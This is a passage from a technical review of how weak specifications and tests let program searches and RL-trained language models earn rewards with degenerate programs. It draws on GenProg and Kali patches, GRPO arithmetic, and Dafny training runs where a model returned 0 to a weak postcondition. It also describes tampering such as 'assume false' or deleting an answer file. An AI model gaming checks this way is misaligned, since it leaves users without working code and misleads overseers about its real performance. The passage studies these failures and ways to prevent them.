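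Checking that the keys were in order missed five of the eight faults. As groups, the postconditions, metamorphic properties and model-based properties each found all eight, though individual properties were less reliable. For example, looking up a newly inserted key does not reveal that the insertion discarded everything else.

Hughes then measured how many random tests each property that detected a fault needed before it failed. He left out the fault that creates duplicate keys because it corrupts the generated trees.

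| Kind of property | Mean number of tests | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 5.8 | 3.1 | 9.8 |
| Metamorphic | 56 | 2.4 | 714 |
| Postcondition | 77 | 7.1 | 245 |

Two properties that permit exactly the same programs can differ greatly in how many tests they need to find a fault. For one fault in union, the postcondition needed 50 tests on average, while the equivalent model-based property needed 8.4. The postcondition looks up one random key in the result, and the model-based property compares the entire contents. The experiment covers one small library, and Hughes wrote both the faults and the properties, so the figures may not carry over to other software.

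Liu and colleagues studied a larger set of faults in 2014. They trained students in metamorphic testing for three hours, then gave them 90 minutes per program to find relations for five Java programs, including one that multiplies matrices. The students found 99 valid relations, which revealed three real faults in the original programs. After fixing those faults, the researchers tested the relations on 4,733 mutants, which are altered versions of the programs with one fault each.

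They scored each set of relations on a scale where 0 means the set found no more faults than watching for crashes, and 1 means it found as many as comparing every output with the correct program's. For the five programs, it took an average of 5, 4, 4, 3 and 6 relations to reach 0.9. Of the 99 relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 on their own and 14 scored below 0.1.

Using dissimilar relations also helped find faults. Four experienced testers sorted the relations into groups of similar ones. Sets with at most one relation from each group found more faults on average than random sets of the same size, though the difference was statistically significant for only three of the five programs taken separately.

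Srinivasan and Kanewala (2021) report in *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* that testers typically use five to nine relations. They ordered relations by the faults each had found in an earlier version of the program. A further relation counted as worth running only if it raised the share of faults found by more than a small threshold. For some programs, the ordering cut the number worth running from eight to four.

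These counts apply to programs that are nearly right. Liu and colleagues explain their result with the *competent programmer hypothesis*, which holds that a faulty program closely resembles the correct one. They draw an analogy with two different polynomials of degree at most m, which can agree on at most m inputs, so a few values usually tell them apart. A degenerate program need not resemble the correct one, and a relation between outputs gives less information than a known value, so adding more relations may not rule out a constant function.

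### Tasks with several right outputs

A specification that permits only one output is too strong when users would accept any of several. For example, a street grid of ten blocks by ten has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners. When Liu and colleagues swap a route's endpoints, they therefore compare only the lengths of the two routes.

The tester can instead require that any two permitted outputs be equivalent:

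R(x, a) and R(x, b) ⇒ a ≈ b.

For routes, a ≈ b means that both are real routes between the same places and have the same length. Checking only the length would allow a route that starts in another city.

We can check that a route is the shortest without a second route-finder if the program also returns a number for every junction, meant to be its distance from the start. The start's number must be 0, and the numbers at the two ends of a street may differ by no more than the street's length. Along any route, the numbers then rise by at most the distance travelled, so no route to the goal can be shorter than the goal's number. If a route follows real streets and has exactly that length, it is therefore one of the shortest.

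Inserting the keys 0 and 1 into a search tree in different orders gives trees with different shapes but the same contents. To test that insertion order doesn't matter, Hughes first wrote a property that required identical trees. It failed on correct code, so he changed it to compare contents. Comparing contents is safe only if the library's other operations also give equivalent results for trees with the same contents, which he tests separately.

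For some tasks, correct programs need not return even equivalent outputs. A function that shuffles a deck of cards may return the cards in any order, so no condition on a single run can rule out a program that always returns the deck unchanged. The tester has to count results over many runs. With three cards and 6,000 fair shuffles, each of the six possible orders should come up about 1,000 times.

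## How does a search for passing programs arrive at a degenerate one?

An automatic search for programs generates candidates, scores them with the checks, and then produces more candidates like those that scored well. Evolutionary tools copy and edit the high-scoring programs, while reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat its rewarded outputs. If the specification is too weak, the intended program and the degenerate ones get the same top score, so the score can't steer the search towards the intended one. The search then usually finds whichever is easiest to reach. This can happen without any intention to cheat.

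### Why degenerate programs are easy to reach

Degenerate programs tend to be short, and a random search is more likely to write a given short program than a given long one. If the search picks each symbol at random from 20 options, the probability is one in 3.2 million for a given five-symbol program and about one in 10³⁹ for a given 30-symbol program. A language model doesn't pick symbols evenly, and one that has seen thousands of sorting functions will probably write a correct sort more readily than a function that returns an empty list. A search that uses a language model is therefore more likely to arrive at a degenerate program on tasks that the model rarely solves.

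Wrong programs that pass can also far outnumber right ones. In *program repair*, a tool tries *patches*, each made up of one or more edits to a faulty program, until the program passes its tests. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) examined 1,104 sets of candidate patches. Typically, a set contained at most one correct patch for a given fault, and wrong patches that passed every test were orders of magnitude more common. If a set contains one correct patch and 100 wrong ones that pass, a tool that tries patches in random order and stops at the first pass has a 1 in 101 chance of stopping at the correct one. Larger sets contained correct patches for more faults, but a tool searching them could still fix fewer faults, partly because they also contained more wrong patches that passed.

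A degenerate program is often only one edit away from the starting program. Inserting "return an empty list" as the first line of a function disables everything below it. A real repair may need two changes that work only together. If there are 1,000 possible edits, a random try has a one in 1,000 chance of picking a particular edit, but only about a one in a million chance of picking a particular pair, or two in a million if the order doesn't matter.

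Partial credit, which is meant to help with this by rewarding programs on the way to a solution, also rewards degenerate programs. A program that returns the empty list passes three of the six sorting checks in the earlier table, and one that sorts the distinct values and repeats the largest passes five. An unfinished attempt at a real sort that crashes passes none. Deleting code also doesn't lower a program's score on tests that never use that code.

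### The arithmetic of training by sampling

Suppose a language model writes the intended program with probability 0.001 and a program that always returns an empty list with probability 0.02. The verifier accepts both and rejects everything else. Training draws eight samples at a time, so a program with probability p appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is 0.8% for the intended program and 14.9% for the empty-list program. The first program to pass is the empty-list one about 95% of the time, since 0.02/0.021 ≈ 0.95.

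A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each sample's reward rᵢ with the rest of its group. It computes an *advantage*,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

and makes samples with a positive advantage more likely. If one sample in eight gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The successful sample's advantage is 0.875/0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each failure's is about −0.38. The formula contains nothing about the program except its reward, so the lone success gets 2.65 whether it sorts the list or discards it.

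A program that passes only some of the checks can get the same advantage. If one program passes half the checks and the other seven pass none, the mean and standard deviation both halve, so the advantage is still 2.65.

When all eight rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Rewarding only the intended program would waste 99.2% of groups. Also accepting the empty-list program raises the share of useful groups from 0.8% to 15.6%. A developer could easily mistake this increase for a sign that the task suits the model better.

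*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, training with GRPO raises a model's success rate above its starting level. Success means a reward of 1, so the result holds even if the rewarded programs are degenerate. It also holds when the verifier is a proof checker, such as the one for the programming language Dafny.

### Why the more common program pulls ahead

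Both programs earn the same reward, so one might expect training to make both more common and keep their ratio the same. A simple model of training shows why the ratio grows instead. Give each possible program i a number zᵢ, called its *logit*, and let the model write that program with probability

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

This formula is called *softmax*. Training adjusts the logits to increase the mean reward, J = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ. Raising zᵢ slightly increases pᵢ at rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and reduces every other pⱼ at rate pᵢpⱼ. Adding up the effects on J gives

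∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J).

If training follows this gradient, each logit changes at a rate of pᵢ(rᵢ − J). In the example, J is 0.021, so rᵢ − J is 0.979 for both rewarded programs. The empty-list program's logit rises at a rate of 0.0196, 20 times as fast as the intended program's 0.00098. The ratio of their probabilities keeps growing because it is e raised to the difference between their logits, and that difference is increasing.

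*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives this equation for the ratio of any two outcomes and concludes that when rewards are equal, the outcome that starts out more likely takes over. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar result for GRPO, where a more common program appears in more samples and so receives more updates.

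In this example, we can give each program a weight wᵢ = e^(zᵢ), scaled so that the weights start equal to the probabilities. The equation above implies that 1/wᵢ falls at the same rate for both rewarded programs. It starts at 50 for the empty-list program and 1,000 for the intended one. When it reaches 1 for the empty-list program, it has fallen only to 951 for the intended one.

If the failures are spread across many different programs, each program's weight hardly changes, and their total weight stays near 0.98. The empty-list program, with a weight of 1, then makes up about half of all samples. The verifier would reward the intended program every time it appeared, but training still lowers that program's probability from 0.001 to about 0.0005, because its weight barely changes while the total weight of all programs almost doubles.

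The calculation gives every program its own logit. In a real language model, programs share parameters, so rewarding one can make similar ones more likely too. Lochab and colleagues tested the effect in a similarly simple setting, a fixed list of outputs, three of them rewarded. Training eventually concentrated on the output most likely at the start. When all outputs started equally likely, it concentrated on whichever one happened to be sampled most often early on.

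Training also provides little signal for correcting the result later. Once the empty-list program makes up 99% of samples, at least 92% of groups contain only successes, and the model learns nothing from them.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group. In their simple model, probabilities can then settle in proportion to the rewards. The intended program's probability would settle at one half in the example, and at 1/64 if the verifier accepted 64 programs. Lochab and colleagues instead penalise uneven probabilities among the rewarded outputs. Both methods can keep the intended program from disappearing, but neither makes it more likely than a degenerate one.

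### GenProg and the empty list

Program repair tools produced degenerate programs years before language models did. GenProg, a tool from 2009, takes a faulty program, some tests the program passes and at least one it fails. It makes many copies of the program and deletes, inserts or replaces statements in them. Copies that pass more tests are more likely to survive and be combined with others.

Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, reports in the slides for a keynote talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013), that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's fix was to "always output the empty set". *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which Weimer co-authored, retells the story and adds that the original program sometimes failed to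 sort correctly. Both accounts are only a few lines long, and they establish that the search produced this program but not how often it did so.

Weimer gives other cases. A web server had a security hole in the code that handles POST requests, which send data to the server. GenProg removed the POST handling, and none of the five tests of normal use caught this. Adding a sixth test led to a good repair. In another experiment, the tests compared the program's output with a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file and output nothing, and according to Lehman and colleagues, the scoring code then gave perfect marks to the other candidates as well. When processor time was limited to stop endless loops, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

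GenProg's score gave the search little guidance towards better repairs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) point out in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that most of the faults in its main benchmark had only one failing test. For those faults, no score lay between the unrepaired program's and a perfect one. According to the lecture slides *Automated Program Repair*, about 99% of candidates have identical test results. When so many candidates score the same, an evolutionary search works much like a random one, which favours patches that need only one edit.

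### Kali, a tool that only deletes

Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches that GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE, had produced for a benchmark of 105 faults in large C programs. They first reran the tests and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They then checked by hand whether each passing patch was correct and whether it was equivalent to a single deletion, which they defined as removing one statement or block, or inserting one "return" or "exit".

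| Tool | Patches examined | Right output on every test | Equivalent to one deletion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

The other 304 GenProg patches passed because of errors in the test scripts. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only whether the program exited normally. A program that exits at once without producing an image can pass that check.

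Even the patches that gave the right output on every test mostly removed features. Often, a single test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so deleting the feature made that test pass without breaking any others. One libtiff patch removed a faulty overflow check and reopened a security hole that could let attackers run their own code.

To see how far deletion alone could get, Qi and colleagues built Kali. It ranks the program's statements by how likely they are to be related to the fault, takes the top 500, and tries three kinds of patch in turn:

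- Force an "if" statement to always take the same branch.
- Insert a "return" before a statement, with a fixed value such as 0 or −1 if the function returns an integer.
- Remove a statement.

Kali had fewer than 1,700 candidate patches for each fault it patched, compared with tens of thousands for the earlier tools. It still found patches that passed all the tests for 27 of the 105 faults, compared with 18 for GenProg and 27 for AE. Kali's patches were correct for three faults, GenProg's for two and AE's for three. Deletion is occasionally the right repair. For two of Kali's three correct patches, the developers had also fixed the fault just by deleting an "if" statement.

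Better tests eliminated GenProg's wrong patches but did not help it find correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the faults it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the faults, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it produced none. One explanation is that GenProg's edits could rarely express a correct repair. The search space of a later tool with a richer set of edits contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults, and only three of those patches were in GenProg's search space.

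The benchmark has weaknesses, since 36 of its 105 "faults" were deliberate changes in what the program should do. But a study of Java programs had similar results. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) ran Java versions of GenProg and Kali and a third tool on 224 bugs, and the three tools produced patches for 47. Qi and colleagues, summarizing that study, say that only 8 of 42 patches checked by hand were undoubtedly correct.

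### What later repair tools did about it

Repair researchers call a patch *overfitted* if it passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. They often check for this by holding some tests back, as Ding (2020) did in *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* for four faults in short student programs. Of GenProg's 25 patches, 12 passed the held-back tests. A version that favoured more varied candidates did about as well, with 13 of 26. For most of the faults, nearly all the patches passed or nearly all failed, whichever search produced them. Ding takes this as a sign that the strength of the tests matters more than the search strategy, though four faults is a very small sample.

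Other tools generate new inputs. DiffTGen, which Ding describes, looks for inputs that make the patched and original programs produce different outputs, and a person then judges which output is right. It identified about half of the overfitted patches it was tested on.

*Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (Zhang, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for a person by discarding any patch that crashes on a generated input. The paper illustrates the problem with a binary search function whose only test looks for the last of 100 elements. A patch that always checks that element's position passes the test but fails on other arrays. A generated input with a shorter array can expose this patch if reading outside the array causes a crash. However, not crashing is a weak property, because a function that always answers "found" would also pass the original test and never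 crash.

Information from outside the tests can also help. Prophet learned from a large collection of human repairs which patches tend to be correct, and it uses what it learned to choose among patches that the tests alone can't distinguish. It produced correct patches for 14 faults in the benchmark, compared with two for GenProg.

### Metamorphic relations as part of the score

Sobania, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *MTGP*, added metamorphic relations to the score of an evolutionary search that writes programs from scratch. They used three small tasks, each with two relations:

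- Count the odd numbers in a list. Adding 2, 4 and 6 any number of times must not change the count, and adding 1, 3 and 5 must increase it.
- Turn an exam score into a grade. A higher score must give an equal or better grade, and a lower score an equal or worse one.
- Label a number "small", "large" or neither. A larger number must get an equal or higher label, and a smaller number an equal or lower one.

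The ordinary search used 25, 50 or 100 examples with known answers. The new version used the same examples plus enough relation tests to make 200 cases. The table shows how many of 100 runs ended with a program that solved all 1,000 unseen test cases, first without the relation tests and then with them.

| Task | 25 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count odd numbers | 28 → 20 | 46 → 35 | 64 → 59 |
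| Grade | 4 → 14 | 12 → 15 | 23 → 33 |
| Small or large | 2 → 7 | 11 → 25 | 35 → 29 |

Relations increased the number of successful runs in five of the nine comparisons. Sobania and colleagues put more weight on the *generalisation rate*, the number of runs that solved the unseen cases divided by the number that solved the training cases. Relations raised this rate in seven comparisons. They do better on this measure because fewer runs solved the training cases once those cases included relation tests. Known answers helped much more than relations. On the grade task, 200 examples with known answers gave 45 successful runs, while 25 such examples plus 175 relation tests gave 14.

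Trivial programs could still score well. A program that gives every student a B satisfies both grade relations, because they allow equal grades. With 25 examples, it passes all 175 relation tests and any example whose answer is B. A program that always gives the same label does equally well on the third task.

The search chose each parent by going through the cases in random order and keeping only the candidates that did best on each. With 25 examples, the first case was a relation test seven times in eight. A constant program always survives that case, even when a program that gets several grades right is eliminated for breaking the relation. Constants may therefore have kept some promising candidates from being chosen as parents, although the experiment didn't measure this. No constant could count as a solution, because the examples had different answers. The relations still helped on this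 task because they exclude programs that match the examples but give a worse grade for a higher score somewhere between them.

For counting odd numbers, the first relation requires that adding 2, 4 and 6 to a list leave the result unchanged, and the second requires that adding 1, 3 and 5 increase it. Every constant program fails the second relation, but a program that only counts how often 1 occurs satisfies both on every list. On [7, 9] it returns 0 instead of 2, so a labelled example with an odd number other than 1 can expose it.

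## What do language models do when a proof checker gives the reward?

A proof checker accepts a program only with a proof that the program meets its specification on every allowed input. A model therefore can't earn the reward by storing answers to a few tests, but it can still earn it with a degenerate program if the specification is too weak. In a 2026 training run, a model did this with a program that returned 0.

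### What an accepted proof guarantees

Most of the work described here uses one of three languages: Dafny, Verus (an extension of Rust) and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, the author writes the specification next to the code. The tool translates both into logical statements, called *proof obligations*, and passes them to an automatic solver. The solver usually needs hints, especially *loop invariants*, which are conditions that hold before and after every pass through a loop. For a maximum function, one invariant is that the current candidate is at least as large as every element read so far. In Lean, the author writes more of the proof and the checker confirms each step.

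A program that the proof checker accepts meets its specification, but the checker also rejects correct programs whose proofs lack a necessary hint. This favors degenerate programs, which are already easy to sample because they are short. For example, a program that returns 0 has no loop, so it needs no loop invariant.

A model can also try to get a program accepted by tampering with the task. It can replace a postcondition with "true", or write "assume false", a contradiction from which the solver can prove anything. Such a program doesn't have to satisfy the original specification, so it isn't degenerate. A grader can catch this by comparing the specification before and after the model's edits and searching for forbidden commands, but these checks can't detect a specification that was weak from the start.

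### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues call writing a program and its proof from a formal specification *vericoding*. For their benchmark, which includes the sorting task that a model solved with an empty list, they collected 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They ran their experiments on the 10,868 that remained after checks on compilation, formatting and quality.

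Nine language models from 2025 attempted the tasks without further training. Each model had five attempts at a task, or ten for a set of difficult tasks on large-number arithmetic, and saw the checker's error messages after a failure. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The Lean figure excludes a separate group of 4,006 tasks.

Bursuc and colleagues kept that group apart because its specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. Between them, the models solved 42% of its tasks, compared with 27% of the other Lean tasks. GPT-5 alone solved 38%, compared with 18%. Weak specifications may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also come from a different source and may be easier for other reasons.

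The researchers read five randomly chosen successes for each language and source, roughly 120 programs in total. About 9% of the specifications (only about eleven) were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

Bursuc and colleagues don't count a trivial solution to a weak specification as cheating. They describe the faulty specifications as "perfectly valid vericoding tasks, just different tasks than originally intended", and hold whoever writes the specification responsible. This is reasonable for their main experiment, which gave the models no plain-language description of the task. A model given only "the result is at least 0" can't infer that somebody wanted a harder computation. But a user who needs that computation still has no working program, so the success rate, which measures how often models meet specifications, can be higher than the rate at which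 they produce useful code.

When the researchers added the descriptions for one group of tasks, the share of tasks that at least one model solved fell from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. These figures count only what the checker accepted, so they don't show whether the descriptions led models to write the intended program where a trivial one would have passed.

### A training run in Dafny

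Max Tan, who also worked on the benchmark, then used Dafny's verification results to train a model in an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026). Tan started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. The tasks were programming problems translated into Dafny, 618 for training and 265 for validation. Each prompt contained a description of the problem, the formal specification and an empty function to fill in.

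The two sets total 883 tasks, the same number that Bursuc and colleagues had from this source before their checks removed 206. The run therefore probably included tasks that those checks removed.

For each prompt, the model wrote eight programs, and training with a variant of GRPO made those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward had three levels:

- 1.0 if the program compiled and Dafny accepted the proof.
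- 0.1 if the program compiled but the proof failed.
- 0 otherwise.

A guard compared each program's preconditions and postconditions with the originals, ignoring differences in spacing, and searched for commands that switch off checking. A program that failed the guard received a reward of 0.

The mean reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581 at step 430. By the last step, 500, it had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on the training tasks had reached 0.752. Tan interprets the widening gap between the two as overfitting.

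Because of the partial credit, the mean reward can exceed the share of programs that Dafny accepted. If V is that share, the mean is V if no other program compiled and V + 0.1(1 − V) if all the others did. A mean of 0.581 therefore corresponds to a V between 53.4% and 58.1%, so most of the increase came from accepted proofs.

Tan examined the model's outputs for five validation prompts, saved throughout training. The accepted programs were often very short, and the outputs for each prompt soon became nearly identical.

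One task, Cowbell Packing, gives the program two integers and a list. Its only postcondition is that the result is at least 0. The model's whole program was "result := 0", and Dafny accepted it. The guard did not reject it because the model had left the specification unchanged.

### Is it a fault to call a supplied helper?

In Farm-area, another of the saved tasks, the specification came with a helper function that computes ab − a − b + 1 from the side lengths a and b. The postcondition requires the result to equal the helper's output, and the model's program calls the helper and returns its result. Tan classes both this program and the Cowbell program as *specification hacking* because the model got the reward without working out an algorithm.

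The Cowbell program gives a useless answer on most inputs, while the Farm-area program always gives the value that the specification defines, which is the only value that satisfies the postcondition. If the formula is right, the Farm-area program does what the user wanted. A programmer who found a function with that formula in a codebase would normally be expected to call it, and copying the formula into the new function would add nothing.

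The objection makes more sense if the purpose is to teach or measure programming. A model that learns to find and call a helper may earn high rewards without getting better at writing loops or invariants. Its score is then weak evidence of how well it would do on a task whose specification describes the answer without computing it, as the two conditions for sorting do.

A helper can also be a bad implementation even if its results are right. Specifications often define a function in the simplest way, which may be far too slow to run. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write executable specifications, gives a correct program only half the full reward if it needs more than about ten million steps on the largest allowed input and a much faster method exists. It also classes a specification as "tautological" if the specification gives an algorithm for finding the answer instead of a condition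 on the answer.

Dafny and Verus also allow *ghost* functions, which a specification can use but the running program can't call. Bursuc and colleagues made some helpers ghost functions to prevent direct calls. In Farm-area, a model could still copy the formula from the helper's definition, so this helps only if the definition can't serve as the program.

### Training on filtered tasks

Tan next tried to remove the tasks that made such solutions possible. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on how faithfully the specification matched the description, and on how much of the solution it gave away. Tan kept 1,149 tasks, 919 for training and 230 for testing. These included only 196 of the 677 benchmark tasks from the source used in the first run. The filter also removed tasks for being too easy, so the other 481 did not necessarily have weak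 specifications.

A new run on the filtered tasks did much worse. The table gives each mean reward and the range of accepted shares consistent with it under the partial-credit rule.

| Run | Stage | Mean reward on held-out tasks | Possible share accepted by Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Before training | 0.022 | 0% to 2.2% |
| First | Best | 0.581 | 53.4% to 58.1% |
| First | End | 0.539 | 48.8% to 53.9% |
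| Filtered | Before training | 0.003 | 0% to 0.3% |
| Filtered | Best | 0.247 | 16.3% to 24.7% |
| Filtered | End | 0.097 | 0% to 9.7% |

The final mean of 0.097 could result from 97% of the programs compiling and none passing the proof check, though Tan's summary treats it as a pass rate of 9.7%. Training reward also fell over the same period, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline.

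The drop from 0.581 to 0.247 doesn't measure how much the first run's result depended on weak specifications, because the filter made the tasks harder by design and the second run also required a different output format. The saved outputs prove that the model used degenerate solutions, but they cover only five of 265 validation prompts, and Tan didn't measure how common such solutions were in the whole set.

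The thesis defines a "hack rate" as the share of accepted programs that changed the specification or used a forbidden command. By that definition, a program that returns 0 in the Cowbell task is a strict success. Many accepted programs could therefore be degenerate even if the hack rate were zero.

In a third run, Tan used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, and let it make up to four attempts at each filtered task, showing it Dafny's error messages between attempts. The share of tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 32.5%, then ended at 31.1%. The improvement came almost entirely from better first attempts. Of 90 successes in the saved validation logs, 87 came on the first attempt.

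When the model's first attempt failed, a later attempt was empty or nearly empty in 52.5% of cases in the training logs. The reward may have contributed to this, because an empty function body that compiles earns 0.1, the same as a serious attempt that lacks only one invariant.

### Do wrongly rewarded programs change what a model learns?

Tan's runs show that a model will collect rewards for degenerate programs, but they don't show whether this harms its work on other tasks. Testing that requires training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a weak check and one with a stronger check. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this with ordinary tests instead of proofs, and set the main analysis in advance.

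Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang evaluated both groups on 292 other tasks, using the larger kind of test set.

The models trained on the stronger tests did better by 0.20 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Before the experiment, Zhang set 1.5 points as the smallest difference that would count as a loss of ability, so the result rules out a loss of that size in this setting. Both groups improved over the untrained model, so the gap isn't small because training failed altogether.

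Among the rewarded programs, 2,821 passed the weak original tests but failed the additional ones. Zhang checked them all under written rules and found that 47.6% were wrong. The rest had failed for other reasons, such as faulty additional tests, invalid inputs or time limits. In two other model families, the share of wrong programs was 45.4% and 62.8%.

Suspect programs, which pass the original tests but fail the additional ones, made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Doubling the length of training didn't increase their share. One would expect GRPO to make them more common, because it gives a wrong program that passes the same advantage as a right one. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was suspect, so training reinforced only suspect code.

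Zhang attributes this to the weak tests selecting mistakes the model already made. Untrained models produced the same wrong outputs on most of the tasks where the errors kept recurring. Zhang also drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. This share correlated strongly (0.80) with the suspect share during training, so a simple check before training could predict where problems would occur.

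These wrong programs mostly looked like honest attempts, and they shared no single trick that the model could learn. In the largest group of recurring errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. "Return 0" and "call the helper" can earn rewards on many tasks, so training could reinforce them much more easily. That may be why Tan's model converged on a few templates while Zhang's did not, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to test this explanation.

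Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a verifier that consistently accepted certain wrong answers led to effects ranging from weaker results to a collapse in training. Random errors did not have this effect. Zhang's own result covers only short training runs on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that larger models would be equally unaffected.

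### Freezing the specification

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) concentrated on tampering in a larger training effort, described in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. They trained Qwen models of up to 35 billion parameters to write programs and proofs, using the checker's detailed error reports as well as its verdict. A model works on a task for up to 20 turns, and its best submission counts.

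Partial credit depends on how many proof obligations the program meets. If the model's own program determined that list, the model could add a loop invariant that is always true and collect credit for proving it. Ma and colleagues therefore count the obligations from the original task before the model starts. They also require the submitted specification to match the original exactly. The scores make tampering worse than an honest failure:

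| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof, specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

On held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of programs with human-written specifications, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, it reached 71.0%. On SWE-Proof, which builds formal models of real issues in Python projects, the success rate rose from 56.3% to 100%.

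None of these measures would catch the Cowbell program. It leaves the specification unchanged and has a complete proof, so it would receive a top score. The value of the success rates therefore still depends on the quality of the original specifications.

SWE-Proof provides a partial outside check in a further experiment, where the model also had to write a patch for the real project and the project's own hidden tests checked it. The share of issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, well short of the 100% for proofs. Weak specifications are only one possible reason for the gap, because the proof covers a simplified model of the issue while the tests run the actual code.

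### When the model writes the specification

People have written few formal specifications, so researchers would like models to write them too. The easiest degenerate solution is then to write a postcondition that is always true or a precondition that no input can meet.

In *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a Dafny program without its specification and must write the specification, along with any hints the proof needs. If the reward depended only on whether Dafny verified the program, the specification `ensures true`, which any result satisfies, would earn full reward every time.

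Their reward gives 0.05 for readable output, 0.15 if it compiles and 0.30 if Dafny accepts the proof. The last 0.50 depends on what share of a set of wrong outputs, prepared in advance, the new specification rejects. To prepare them, the researchers run the program on an input, note the output and ask a language model for plausible wrong values. For a maximum function and the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the wrong values include 3, 14 and 100. A specification that only requires a result at least as large as every element rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100.

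An always-true postcondition would earn 0.50 for the first three stages. A serious specification that compiles but whose proof fails earns only 0.20, so a model in training could learn to prefer the empty one. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to conditions such as "true" as a postcondition or "false" as a precondition. A postcondition such as "the result equals itself" might get past a filter that looks only for those words, and it would then keep its 0.50 without rejecting any wrong outputs.

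A model can also make the opposite mistake and write a postcondition that is always false, which rejects every output, right or wrong. Requiring Dafny to prove the program correct first rules this out. When the researchers removed the reward for that proof from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but the share of specifications that Dafny could verify fell below its level before reinforcement learning. For a 7-billion-parameter model tested on an unfamiliar set of programs, training with the full reward raised the share of wrong outputs rejected from 18.2% to 24.3%, so the specifications still let through about three quarters of them.

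Another way to reward strength is to compare the model's specification with an existing reference. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write Dafny specifications and counted how often these were at least as strong as the reference. Huang and colleagues tested a reward of this kind, which the model receives when Dafny can prove that its specification implies the reference.

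The comparison reward can fail because the reference specification may itself be too weak. In one example, a program searches a list for an item with a given name. The reference requires only that if the program returns "found", the item is in the list, so a search that always returns "not found" satisfies it. With the comparison reward, the model added a condition covering only the first item in the list, which was enough to exceed the reference and earn the full reward. The model trained on wrong outputs covered every position.

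Testing whether a specification rejects wrong outputs is informative only if the program is known to be correct. A model that writes both could submit a program that returns 0 with the postcondition "the result is 0". The proof would succeed and the specification would reject every other output, so both would pass whatever the task was. Something other than the program and its specification must therefore establish that they match the task.

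*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) has a benchmark of 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python, in which a solution succeeds only if the specification covers the written requirements and a proof checker accepts the program. *AuXSpec* uses test cases instead of written requirements, and gives zero to a model that copies them into its program or writes a precondition that excludes a test value.

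### Self-play without a task description

In *self-play*, one model invents problems and another solves them, so there may be no description to compare a specification with. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for Verus, in which a *proposer* writes specifications and a *solver* writes programs and proofs, then trains on its accepted solutions. If the proposer earned a reward whenever the solver succeeded, the two could converge on postconditions that are always true and both succeed every time.

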